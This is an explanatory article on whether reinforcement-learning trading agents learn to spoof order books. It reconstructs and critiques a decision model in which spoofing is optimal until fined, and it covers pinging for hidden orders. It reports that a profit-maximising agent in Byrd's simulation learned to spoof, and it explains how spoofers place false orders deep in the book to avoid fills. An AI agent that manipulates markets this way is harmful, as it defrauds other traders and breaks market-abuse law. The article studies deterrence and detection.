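# Do reward-maximising trading agents learn to spoof, and do fines and uncertain liquidity stop them?

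## Spoofing, the order book and trading as a decision problem

Spoofing is market manipulation in which a trader places buy or sell orders intending to cancel them before they trade. Other traders mistake these orders for real supply or demand and adjust their own orders, which moves the price and lets the spoofer trade at a better one. United States law has forbidden spoofing by name on futures and derivatives exchanges since 2010, and European Union law treats it as market manipulation.

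Exchanges now run almost entirely on electronic orders, and computer programs send many of them. Some of these programs learn by trial and error which orders earn the most. If profit is such a program's only goal, nothing in that goal rules out false orders, so whether it learns to spoof depends largely on whether spoofing is profitable. That depends on how other traders respond, what it costs to place and cancel orders, and the chance and size of a fine.

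### The limit order book

A limit order book is the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders, each with a price and a quantity. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) states that more than half of the world's financial markets trade through electronic order books. The table shows a small invented book for one company's shares, before and during a spoof. Prices move in steps, or ticks, of one cent.

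| Side | Price | Shares before the spoof | Shares once the spoofer's orders are in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.04 | 500 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 | 600 (200 from the spoofer, genuine) |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 | 2,400 (2,000 from the spoofer, false) |
| Buy | $9.98 | 500 | 2,500 (2,000 from the spoofer, false) |

Before the spoof, the highest price anyone offers to pay (the best bid) is $10.00, and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell (the best ask) is $10.02. The gap between them (the spread) is two cents, and the point halfway between them (the mid-price) is $10.01. Liquidity is good when the spread is narrow and there are large quantities bid and offered near it, because traders can then buy or sell without moving the price much.

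Suppose someone sends an order to buy 400 shares at any price. It immediately buys the 300 shares offered at $10.02 and then 100 of those offered at $10.03, so the best ask rises to $10.03. An order that trades on arrival is a market order. If the buyer had refused to pay more than $10.02, the order would have bought only 300 shares, and the order for the other 100 would have stayed in the book as the new best bid. An order that waits like this is a limit order, and its owner can cancel it any time before it trades. When several orders wait at the same price, the exchange typically fills the earliest first, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes.

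Traders watch the book because it helps them to predict prices. The usual summary is the order-book imbalance:

imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

Order-book imbalance runs from −1, when there are only sell orders, to +1, when there are only buy orders. Gould and Bonart's version counts only the orders at the best bid and best ask. They computed it for ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014 and used it to predict whether the mid-price would next go up or down. The relationship between imbalance and the next price move was statistically strong for every stock. Compared with a baseline that ignored imbalance, it improved predictions by about 50–60% for stocks priced below $50 and by 10–30% for stocks above $100, where a one-cent tick is much smaller relative to the price. The order book therefore contains useful information, and spoofers exploit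 the traders who use it.

### One spoof, step by step

For example, a trader with 200 shares could sell them at once for $10.00 each, but instead places a genuine order to sell them at $10.03. Other sellers already have 400 shares waiting ahead of it at that price and another 300 at a lower price, so the order might never trade without a spoof. The trader then adds two false buy orders, for 2,000 shares at $9.99 and 2,000 at $9.98. Waiting buy orders now total 5,200 shares, against 1,400 on the sell side. The imbalance over the three price levels, which was zero before the spoof, is now 3,800/6,600, or about 0.58.

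Traders who read the book now expect the price to rise. The sellers at $10.02 raise the price of their 300 shares to $10.04, and the owners of 300 of the other shares at $10.03 do the same. The best ask is now $10.03, with 100 shares ahead of the spoofer's 200 in the queue. A buyer who fears having to pay more later takes all 300. The spoofer then cancels the false orders, and the book gradually returns to its earlier state. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) shows an alleged real case in which the whole cycle lasted 0.6 seconds.

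The spoofer makes $6 more than an immediate sale would have brought, or three cents on each of 200 shares. An honest seller willing to wait could have asked $10.02 and made $4 more than an immediate sale if a buyer came. The false orders therefore added $2 and, more importantly, attracted a buyer. That buyer paid a cent a share more than the undisturbed book offered and so lost $3, of which $2 went to the spoofer and $1 to the bystander who owned the other 100 shares. The sellers who withdrew their offers at $10.02 lost a sale. Such sums become worthwhile only with larger orders and many repetitions, both of which are easy to automate.

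Simulated markets show a similar split between winners and losers. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a scripted spoofer into an artificial market with about a thousand other programmed traders. The ten that traded on order-book imbalance did worse when the spoofer was active. The rest, which ignored the book, did better, presumably because the ten had been profiting at their expense and no longer could. Wang and colleagues found that spoofing reduced the total gains from trade in their simulated market. Once every trader had adapted, fewer of them learned from the book, but some still did, so the market stayed open to manipulation.

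The spoofer runs a risk too, because a false order is a binding offer while it stands. Suppose that, just after the false orders go in, a large investor sells 2,700 shares at any price. The sale fills the bids for 300 shares at $10.00, then the 400 that other buyers had placed earlier at $9.99, and then the spoofer's 2,000 at the same price. The spoofer now holds 2,000 more shares, despite wanting to hold fewer. If the spoofer can resell them for only $9.95 each, the loss is $80, more than thirteen times the gain from a successful spoof.

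Spoofers avoid fills mainly by placing their false orders away from the best price. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the spoofer keeps its false bids one tick behind the best bid. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call a large false order at the best price extremely risky, since any program looking for a discount on a large trade could fill it. They write that in practice spoofers place the orders deeper, at a distance chosen to move the price as much as possible with as little chance of a fill as possible. An imbalance computed from the best prices alone therefore misses the spoof. In the example, it stays at zero, with 300 shares on each side, after the false orders are placed.

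Fabre and Challet also trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from Coinbase to predict how a new order shifts the price over the following second. They used those predictions to calculate the expected gain from using an order as a spoof, and concluded that 31% of large orders could spoof the market. This figure measures the opportunity to spoof rather than the number of actual spoofs, because a large honest order can move other traders just as a false one does.

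### The legal definitions and two neighbouring practices

American law distinguishes honest orders from false ones by the trader's intent. Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on spoofing to the *Prohibited transactions* section of the U.S. Code, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* (Canellos, Rangwala and colleagues, 2016) summarises how the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), interprets the ban. Under this reading, the agency must prove that the trader intended to cancel the order, but not that the trader meant to move the price, and a single instance is enough. The ban does not cover reckless, negligent or accidental conduct, which leaves open what counts as intent when an algorithm chose the orders.

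The EU rule depends more on effect. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), covers orders and cancellations that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It explicitly mentions algorithmic strategies, and Article 15 prohibits such conduct. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists "layering and spoofing" among its indicators of manipulation and describes it as placing large or multiple orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, in order to trade on the other side. Layering is spoofing with false orders at several prices, as in the example. An amendment that took effect on 5 August 2026, according to Mondaq, allows authorities to assess such patterns over periods shorter or longer than a trading day. The European Commission's *Annexes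 to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describe this as particularly relevant to algorithmic trading.

Pinging resembles spoofing in that the trader places orders and cancels them almost at once, but the orders are small and are meant to detect hidden orders. Unlike a spoofer, who needs other traders to notice and believe the false order, a pinger does not need to mislead anyone about demand. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, treated pinging as controversial but not illegal, although the European Commission's list includes "ping orders" as a separate indicator of manipulation.

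In trade-based manipulation, a trader moves the price by real purchases and sales. In a pump and dump, for example, a trader buys shares, keeps buying (or spreads good news) until others follow, and sells out near the top. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues use "trade-based" more broadly, to include spoofing and pinging, and *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) also counts spoofing as trade-based. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about deterrence, because spoofing has different costs from manipulation by real trades. Someone who manipulates by real trades has to pay for the shares and risk holding them. A spoofer's false orders tie up little money unless they are filled, so the costs that might discourage spoofing are mainly accidental fills, fees and fines.

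### Trading as a Markov decision process

Weighing those costs against the gain requires an exact description of the trader's choices and their consequences. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the shares the trader holds, the volumes in the book and the trader's own waiting orders. The actions are what the trader can do in that state, such as buy, sell, place a false order, cancel an order or wait. Each action brings a reward, a number that can combine trading profit, fees and fines. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state.

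"Markov" means that these chances are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. The state must therefore include the trader's own orders. Otherwise, a moment when 4,000 false shares are waiting would be the same state as a moment of honest demand, although the best next move is different. If the trader cannot observe part of the state, such as hidden orders, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the trader acts on beliefs about the state.

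A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less: it multiplies a reward once for each step the reward lies in the future. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues set it at 0.95, so that a dollar ten steps away counts as about 60 cents. The value V(s) of a state s is the discounted total that the optimal policy can expect from there on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

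V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the immediate reward for its best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to.

An example with invented probabilities uses the seller of 200 shares and measures every outcome against selling at once for $10.00, which is therefore worth zero. An honest order at $10.02 finds a buyer 40% of the time, for a gain of $4, and otherwise the trader sells at $10.00 one step later. Its value is 0.95 × 0.40 × 4, or $1.52. The false orders lead to the $6 sale 60% of the time, end in the $80 accident 2% of the time, and otherwise achieve nothing. Their value is 0.95 × (0.60 × 6 − 0.02 × 80), or $1.90. With these numbers,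 spoofing is the optimal action, worth 38 cents more than the honest order.

Small changes can reverse that result. An expected fine, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, changes the reward. A 1% chance of a $50 fine costs 50 cents per attempt and makes the honest order optimal. Liquidity uncertainty, or doubt about whether a false order will bring forward the trade the spoofer wants, changes the transition probabilities. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 50%, and the failed attempts achieve nothing, the value of spoofing drops to $1.33 and the honest order is again optimal. Raising the chance of the accident from 2% to 3% also makes the honest order optimal. The calculation does not include intent or deception, and it values a false order, like any other action, only by its likely consequences.

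### Learning without knowing the probabilities

Solving the Bellman equation requires the probabilities and rewards, which a trader in a real market does not have. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, the agent, works towards a good policy from experience. Its best-known member is probably Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects the entry:

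Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket is the difference between the estimate from the latest experience and the previous table entry, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the entry. With enough varied experience, the entries approach the true values, and the agent can then pick the action with the highest entry.

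The agent may need many attempts to learn how much an action is worth. Suppose α is 0.1, the entry for placing false orders starts at zero, and the agent has already learned that the state after a successful spoof is worth $6 and the state after the accident −$80. One success raises the entry to $0.57. If the next attempt ends in the accident, the entry falls to about −$7.09. It would take eleven successes in a row to bring it back above the $1.52 of the honest order, but an agent that always chose the highest entry would not make another attempt. Designers therefore make such agents take some actions at random. An agent that explores too little can miss spoofing where it is optimal, and one that happens to meet no accident early on can overrate it.

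### Three separate questions

The policy an agent learns can thus differ from the optimal policy. It takes different kinds of evidence to establish whether spoofing is optimal in a given model, whether a learning algorithm finds it, and whether trading systems deployed in real markets do it.

We can calculate whether spoofing is optimal in a model, but the answer is only as reliable as the rewards and probabilities we use. In the example above, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of an accident changed the answer. In 2015, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues used a small model and found that spoofing was optimal in most states when it cost the same as honest trading, and in none once they added a large enough penalty.

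Whether an algorithm learns to spoof has to be tested by experiment, because it depends on which actions the agent has, what its states include, how much it explores, and whether the traders around it react to orders. In 2022, Byrd's profit-maximising agent learned to spoof in a simulated market that included traders who respond to order-book imbalance. An agent trained only on a recording of past orders would have little chance of learning to spoof, because the recorded traders cannot react to its orders.

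Evidence about deployed systems has to come from real markets, where it is harder to get. Public order data are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell whether the trader who cancelled a buy order also sold on the other side of the book. A firm's order limits or surveillance may also block behaviour that its algorithm would otherwise have learned. Even a proven case of spoofing may not involve learning, because a person can choose the strategy and use an algorithm to carry it out. For example, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Sarao in 2015. According to Wang and colleagues, it alleged that he had used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders and had replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

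## A small decision model in which spoofing is optimal until it is fined

A small enough decision model can be solved exactly to show whether spoofing is the optimal policy. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (online 2015; IEEE conference proceedings 2016) built one with eight states and nine actions. They solved it first with equal costs for honest and manipulative orders, then with a heavy charge on manipulative orders, and finally with manipulative orders that often fail. They concluded that fines deter spoofing better than uncertainty about whether it will work. A large enough fine does stop spoofing in the model. The evidence that fines work better than uncertainty is much weaker, because it depends on ties between honest and manipulative actions and on an order that has no cost, apparently by oversight.

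### Two contracts and a missing seller

The trader in the model trades two futures contracts, A and B, in a rising market. A futures contract commits its holder to buy or sell on a later date at a price fixed now. While prices rise, whoever holds the most contracts profits most, and the trader's goal is to hold two As and three Bs. The eight states are the holdings a trader can have on the way to that goal, spread over two grids.

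| | One B | Two Bs | Three Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid, two As | s2 | no seller | goal |
| First grid, one A | s1 | s3 | s4 |
| Second grid, two As | s6 | s7 | goal |
| Second grid, one A | s5 | no seller | s8 |

Each purchase or sale moves the trader one square. The square marked "no seller" represents missing liquidity. A trader who tries to enter it finds no counterparty and stays put. In s2, for example, the trader holds two As and one B and needs two more Bs, but nobody will sell the first of them. The trader can get around this honestly by selling an A, buying two Bs and then buying the A back.

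Each of the four honest actions (buy A, sell A, buy B, sell B) has a spoofing version that also moves the obstacle, and the ninth action is to do nothing. To "spoof-buy" B in s2, the trader places a large false order to sell B, cancels it, and then buys B at a better price. The model treats this sequence as one action. It moves the obstacle from the top row to the bottom row, completes the purchase, and puts the trader in s7 on the second grid, one purchase away from the goal. A spoof on the second grid moves the obstacle back to the top row.

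In the baseline, moving from one square to another carries a penalty of 1, whether the order is honest or manipulative. An order that would take the trader off the edge of the grid is never filled, so it carries no penalty, but if it is manipulative it still shifts the obstacle. Running into the obstacle carries a penalty of 1 with a manipulative order and none with an honest one. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and all actions have deterministic outcomes.

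These rewards leave out the better price that a spoofer gets. In this model, a spoof can only save time, by opening a shorter route to the goal.

### Spoofing beats honest trading in one state

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues solved the model by value iteration, which starts from a guess at each state's value and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The table gives the optimal actions they found in each run. Where a cell lists several actions, they are equally good.

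| State | Equal costs | Manipulative orders cost 4.53 | Spoof shifts the obstacle 50% of the time | Spoof shifts the obstacle 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | buy A, buy B, spoof-buy A | buy B | spoof-buy B | spoof-buy B |
| s2 | spoof-buy B | sell A | spoof-buy A, spoof-sell B | sell A |
| s3 | buy B, spoof-buy A, spoof-buy B | buy B | buy B, spoof-buy B | buy B, spoof-buy B |
| s4 | buy A, spoof-buy A | buy A | buy A, spoof-buy A | buy A, spoof-buy A |
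| s5 | buy A, spoof-buy A, spoof-buy B | buy A | buy A | buy A |
| s6 | buy B | buy B | buy B | spoof-buy B |
| s7 | buy B, spoof-buy B | buy B | buy B, spoof-buy B | buy B, spoof-buy B |
| s8 | buy A, spoof-buy A | buy A | buy A, spoof-buy A | buy A, spoof-buy A |

With equal costs, spoofing is among the optimal actions in seven of the eight states, which is why Martínez-Miranda and colleagues say that it occurs in most of them. In six of the seven, an honest action does as well, and spoofing beats every honest action only in s2. In s4, for example, the trader needs one more A and can buy it directly. Placing a false order first brings no benefit and, at equal cost, does no harm.

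A trader who starts in s1, with one contract of each kind, does not need to enter s2. Buying B twice and then A reaches the goal in three moves, and no other route is shorter. Manipulative policies can at best tie with this one, so any extra charge on manipulative orders, even a hundredth of a unit, makes honest trading the only optimal policy for this trader. The charge of 4.53 matters only to a trader who is already in s2.

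### The fine that makes s2 honest

The paper gives the optimal actions but not the values behind them. The reconstruction below assumes, though the paper does not say so, that the goal keeps giving a reward of 1 at every later step. The goal is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A single reward of 1 would not produce the published table, because the trader would lose 1 on the last purchase to gain 0.95, and would do best never to trade.

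Any state one purchase away from the goal is worth −1 + 0.95 × 20 = 18. Let F be the cost of the spoof. A trader in s2 who spoofs pays F and arrives in s7, so the spoofing route is worth

−F + 0.95 × 18 = 17.1 − F.

The honest route runs from s2 through s1, s3 and s4, and its value comes from working backwards from the goal:

- s4: 18
- s3: −1 + 0.95 × 18 = 16.1
- s1: −1 + 0.95 × 16.1 = 14.295
- s2: −1 + 0.95 × 14.295 = 12.58

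When the spoof costs the ordinary 1, it is worth 16.1, which is 3.52 more than the honest route. It stops being optimal once F exceeds 17.1 − 12.58, or 4.52. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost "up to" 4.53, just above this threshold. This is good evidence that they did count the goal as worth 20. The same assumption reproduces every cell of their table, apart from a complication about one kind of order in the runs with uncertainty.

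Setting the two routes side by side shows where the 4.52 comes from.

| Step | Spoofing route | Honest route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −F (spoof-buy B) | −1 (sell A) |
| 2 | −1 (buy B) | −1 (buy B) |
| 3 | +1 (at the goal) | −1 (buy B) |
| 4 | +1 | −1 (buy A) |
| 5 onwards | +1 | +1 |

The spoofer is ahead by 2 at the third step and by 2 at the fourth, which discounting turns into 2 × 0.9025 and 2 × 0.8574. Adding the 1 that the honest trader loses at the first step gives 4.52. The threshold thus measures how much the honest trader loses by taking a route that is two moves longer. If the spoof saved four moves instead of two, the sum would be 7.70. The threshold therefore can't show how large a real fine should be. The rule behind it does carry over to real fines, which work when their expected cost exceeds what the spoofer gains over the best honest alternative.

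In this model the best honest alternative is unusually poor. Whether anyone will sell a B depends on how many As the trader holds, which no real seller would know or care about. The obstacle never moves unless someone spoofs, so waiting is useless. If each step of waiting in s2 instead had an even chance of bringing a seller, at no cost, waiting would be worth about 14.57, more than the honest detour. Spoofing would then stop being optimal at a cost of 2.53. Lower fines can therefore deter spoofing where honest traders do not have to wait long.

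### When the false order may fail

In the baseline, a spoof always shifts the obstacle. To represent uncertain liquidity, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues lower the probability of a shift to 0.5 in one run and 0.1 in another.

The reconstruction extends easily to any probability p. A trader in s2 who tries to spoof-buy B reaches s7 with probability p. With probability 1 − p the purchase fails, and the trader is still in s2, with the cost paid and the honest route, worth 12.58, still open. One attempt is worth making if

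−F + 0.95 × [18p + 12.58(1 − p)] > 12.58,

which simplifies to

F < 5.15p − 0.63.

The 0.63 is what the trader loses by wasting a step, 5% of 12.58. A spoof that always works is worth making if it costs less than 4.52, as before. If it works half the time, the limit falls to about 1.95. At the ordinary cost of 1, a spoof is worth making only if it works more than 32% of the time, and below 12% the trader would not make it even if it were free.

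Uncertainty and fines therefore both lower the expected payoff from spoofing. A regulator who could halve the chance of success would need a charge less than half as large. The two probabilities that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues tried lie on opposite sides of the break-even point, so we should expect spoofing to survive in s2 at 0.5 and disappear there at 0.1, as their table shows.

Spoofing is still optimal at 0.5, but the optimal actions in s2 are now to spoof-buy another A or spoof-sell the last B, neither of which the grid allows. These orders can never trade, so they cost nothing, and the trader can repeat them until the obstacle moves and then buy two Bs honestly. This is worth 14.57, against 14.38 for repeatedly trying to spoof-buy B at a cost of 1 per attempt. It is also the part of the model most like real spoofing, in which false orders are free as long as nobody fills them.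 A trader with free false orders keeps using them until their chance of success falls to about 19%.

### Ties and a free order at 10%

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues concluded from these runs that spoofing still occurs when its effect is uncertain, and that uncertainty is less effective than fines at stopping it. Manipulative orders appear in six of the eight rows of the 10% column, which seems to support these conclusions, but checking the values leads to a different interpretation.

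In s3, s4, s7 and s8, the manipulative order is worth the same as the honest one. From s4, for example, the trader buys the last A and reaches the goal whether or not the obstacle moves, and pays 1 either way. From s3, spoof-buying B leads to s4 or s8, both worth 18, and an honest purchase leads to s4 at the same cost.

In s1 and s6, a successful spoof blocks the trader's own purchase. These states are therefore not the stronger evidence they appear to be, even though the table lists spoof-buying B as their only optimal action. A trader in s1 wants to buy B and move along the bottom row, which is clear. If the spoof works, the obstacle drops into the square the trader is trying to enter, and the purchase fails. The order does well when the spoof has a 10% chance of working because the purchase then goes through nine times in ten.

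The published result, that spoofing beats an honest purchase even though the honest purchase always goes through, appears only if the manipulative order is free. In the baseline that order never succeeds, and Martínez-Miranda and colleagues may have set its cost to zero for that reason and left it there when they changed the probabilities. By their stated rule, a manipulative order that runs into the obstacle costs 1. With that cost, the honest purchase is worth more than spoof-buying B in both s1 (14.30 against 14.12) and s6 (16.10 against 15.59).

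| State | Published optimum at 10% | Optimum if the order costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | spoofing | honest |
| s2, s5 | honest | honest |
| s3, s4, s7, s8 | tie | tie |
| s6 | spoofing | honest |

At 10%, spoofing no longer earns more than honest trading in any state. Where the two earn the same, an agent may still spoof, and an algorithm that chooses at random between equal actions would do so regularly. Even a tiny extra charge on spoofing would make honest trading the better choice in those states. The same charge would not be enough in the baseline, where spoofing in s2 is ahead by 3.52.

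The claim that fines work better therefore depends on the 50% run. That comparison is uneven because Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of manipulative orders to a level at which spoofing disappeared but tried only two levels of uncertainty. A cost of 3 would have left spoofing optimal in s2, just as a success rate of 50% did. The researchers noticed that nearly all the optimal actions under uncertainty point the same way as the honest actions under fines. They read this as a sign that the market already had enough liquidity in those places, which fits the ties well.

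The better argument for fines is that an authority can set them, whereas it cannot simply decide that false orders will work only one time in ten. How often they work depends on how much other traders rely on the order book. An exchange could perhaps influence this. Wang and colleagues simulated a market that hides some of the price levels nearest the best bid and ask, to make it harder for a spoofer to place misleading orders.

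### Detection and delay

In the model, every manipulative order immediately incurs the charge of 4.53. Real fines reach only some spoofers, partly because traders cancel so many orders for legitimate reasons that regulators have to process millions of records a day to find the manipulative ones (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design*, 2024). Byrd notes that penalties for breaking financial rules often come only years later.

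Both facts fit into the reconstruction. Suppose that the spoof always works and costs the ordinary 1, and that with probability d the trader must also pay a fine n steps later. The fine's expected cost at the moment of the spoof is d × 0.95ⁿ × fine, and it has to outweigh the spoofer's lead of 3.52. So the trader stays honest only if

fine > 3.52 / (d × 0.95ⁿ).

| Chance of detection | Fine due at once | Fine due after 10 steps | Fine due after 50 steps |
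|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.52 | 5.88 | 45.7 |
| 10% | 35.2 | 58.8 | 457 |
| 1% | 352 | 588 | 4,574 |

With a 10% chance of detection and a delay of 50 steps, the fine must be about 457 to deter spoofing, or nearly 23 times the full value of the goal. A smaller fine is enough when the spoof might fail. If false orders work half the time, the fine needed is about 136, even though the trader can then use the orders that cost nothing.

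The effect of delay depends heavily on what counts as a step. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues define a tick of their market as the execution of a new trade, and a busy market can have thousands of trades in a day. With a discount factor of 0.95 per trade, a penalty due a thousand trades later has practically no present value, and no fine that a court could impose would deter the trader. No trading firm discounts money that steeply. For a firm that discounts by 5% a year and expects to pay after three years, the chance of detection affects the fine needed to deter it far more than the delay does. At the same 10% chance of detection, that fine is only about 41.

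A learning algorithm may be closer to the trader in the grid, because its designers choose the discount factor to make training work rather than to reflect how much weight the firm gives next year's legal bills. Its training may also end when it reaches the goal, two steps after the spoof, so a fine at step 50 would never enter its rewards, whatever the amount. The designers could avoid this by charging the expected fine when the algorithm places the false order, as in the formula, but someone would first have to recognise the order as false.

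### The assumed effect of spoofing

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also offer apparent evidence from market data. They simulated three strategies over 92-day periods of rising prices, using the closing values of the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite to represent the two contracts.

| Strategy | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 5.83% | 4.19 points |
| Honest trading | 6.85% | 5.96 points |
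| Spoofing | 7.68% | 5.96 points |

Spoofing outperforms honest trading by 0.83 percentage points. But the simulation uses a series of closing prices, with no order book and no other traders, so nobody could have seen a false order and reacted to it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra growth that follows manipulative actions, which they built into the simulation. The standard deviations for honest trading and spoofing are consistent with this. They match to the last published digit (0.059576), as they would if the spoofer's profit in every period were the honest trader's plus a constant, although a copying error could also explain the match. Either way, the 0.83 points reflect the size of the effect the simulation assumes, not what spoofing earns.

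The decision model has the same weakness. Its other traders appear only as an obstacle that moves with a fixed probability, p, when someone spoofs, however often that happens. Traders who lose money to false orders have reason to stop trusting the order book, as some did when Wang and colleagues simulated a market with a spoofer. In the grid, this would mean that p fell as spoofing became more common, and below 32% the spoof would no longer be worth its ordinary cost in s2. Because the model keeps p fixed, it cannot show whether p would fall that far.

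Martínez-Miranda and colleagues say they chose a grid layout in which both honest and manipulative actions could be optimal, and that manipulation might not be optimal in more complex layouts. The obstacle could also have jumped to other squares, but they allowed only the one jump that let them study the effect of manipulation. These choices suit a model meant to show that spoofing can be optimal and to trace what would change that. But they also mean that the share of states with spoofing, seven out of eight, cannot be used to estimate how often real traders face a situation where spoofing is optimal.

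The model also omits the risk that the false order is filled. Fabre and Challet include this risk in their calculation of a spoofer's costs. At the end of the period, their spoofer must close any unwanted position with a market order and pay the spread, and must complete the genuine order the same way if it has not traded by then. In the grid, a 2% chance of the false order being filled would have much the same effect as a 2% chance of an immediate fine. Without a fine, the resulting loss would have to exceed about 176, or fifty times the spoofer's lead, to make honest trading optimal. A smaller loss would still reduce the fine needed.

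Finally, the agent in this model did not have to discover spoofing. Value iteration works from a complete list of actions, costs and probabilities, so the paper's "reinforcement learning agent" solves a known problem rather than learning by trial and error. Spoofing is also already on the list of actions. With eight states and nine actions, an agent that did learn would have only 72 values to estimate, and by trying actions at random it would soon come across the spoof in s2. In a market, it would have to build the spoof from separate orders and cancellations, each of them ordinary. Byrd's agent did this in 2022, which is stronger evidence about learning than anything in the grid. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tested a learning algorithm on a limited amount of market data. Its results suggest that such algorithms can find profitable round trips,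 in which a trader buys and later sells the same amount and gains from the price changes those trades cause, but this is trade-based manipulation rather than spoofing.

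## Searching for hidden orders when liquidity cannot be seen

The trader in the spoofing model always knew where a seller was missing. Real traders often do not know who is willing to trade, because some orders never appear in the book. Large investors in particular use dark pools, trading venues that do not show bids or offers. Traders can detect hidden orders by pinging. *Optimal trading* (2021) describes pinging in a dark pool as sending small orders to see whether they trigger a trade.

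In 2015, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled pinging as a partially observable Markov decision process and found it optimal until each ping became expensive. They proposed higher trading costs instead of fines because they considered pinging legal, though its legality is disputed. Their model leaves out the main reason to ping, which is to learn about hidden orders.

### Beliefs take the place of states

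In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation o, such as whether an order traded, instead of seeing the state. The observation probability P(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

The agent keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

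The sum over all earlier states s gives the probability that the action would lead to s′. The factor in front of it puts more weight on states that make the observation likely, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict what comes next, so it replaces the state in the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

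The immediate reward is now an average over the belief, and the future value is an average over the possible observations, each of which leads to a new belief b′. An action that earns nothing immediately can therefore be optimal if it leads to a more useful belief.

### What a ping is worth

In an invented example, a trader suspects that a large investor has a hidden order to buy. If the order exists, the trader can buy the visible shares first and resell them to the investor for a $10 gain. If it does not, the trader must resell the shares at a $10 loss. Buying ahead is profitable on average only if the probability of a hidden order is above 0.5. The trader estimates the probability at 0.3, so buying ahead would lose $4 on average.

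The trader can first ping with a small sell order. If the hidden order exists, the ping gets an answer with probability 0.9. If not, some other buyer answers it with probability 0.2. After an answer, the belief rises to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66.

If the ping gets no answer, the probability of a hidden order falls to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05, and the trader does nothing. If it gets an answer, the probability is 0.66, and buying ahead is worth $3.17. The ping gets an answer 41% of the time, so it is worth 0.41 × $3.17, or $1.30, and the trader should send it if it costs less than that.

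At belief b, sending a ping and buying ahead if someone answers is worth 11b − 2 − c, where c is the cost of the ping. Buying ahead without a ping is worth 20b − 10, and doing nothing is worth zero. With one ping available, sending it is the best choice when b lies between (2 + c)/11 and (8 − c)/9.

| Cost of the ping | Lowest belief at which to ping | Highest belief at which to ping |
|---|---|---|
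| $0 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| $1 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| $2 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| $3 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Above $3.50 | never | never |

A higher ping cost narrows the range of confidence in which the trader pings, from both ends. A trader less confident than this gives up, while a more confident one buys ahead without checking. Making pings expensive therefore does not stop a fairly confident trader from buying ahead.

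The best action can change while the visible book stays the same. If a ping costs $1, the trader should ping at a belief of 0.3. At 0.66, the trader should ping again if a second ping is available and its errors are independent of the first ping's. A second answer would raise the belief to 0.90, at which point the trader should buy.

### Doubt about the present and chance in the outcome

Suppose instead that the trader knows the hidden order exists, but that 34% of the time the investor cancels it before the trader can resell. Buying ahead still has a 66% chance of success and is worth about the same as before. A ping is now worth nothing, because it could only confirm what the trader already knows.

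Martínez-Miranda and colleagues use "uncertainty" both for the trader's doubt about whether hidden liquidity exists and for the runs in which a manipulative order shifts the obstacle only some of the time. Only the second is liquidity uncertainty in the sense used for spoofing, and it makes manipulation less attractive, whereas doubt about hidden orders can make it more attractive. In the example, a ping is worth the most, $3.50, to a trader who thinks there is a 0.5 probability that hidden liquidity exists, and nothing to one who is certain either way.

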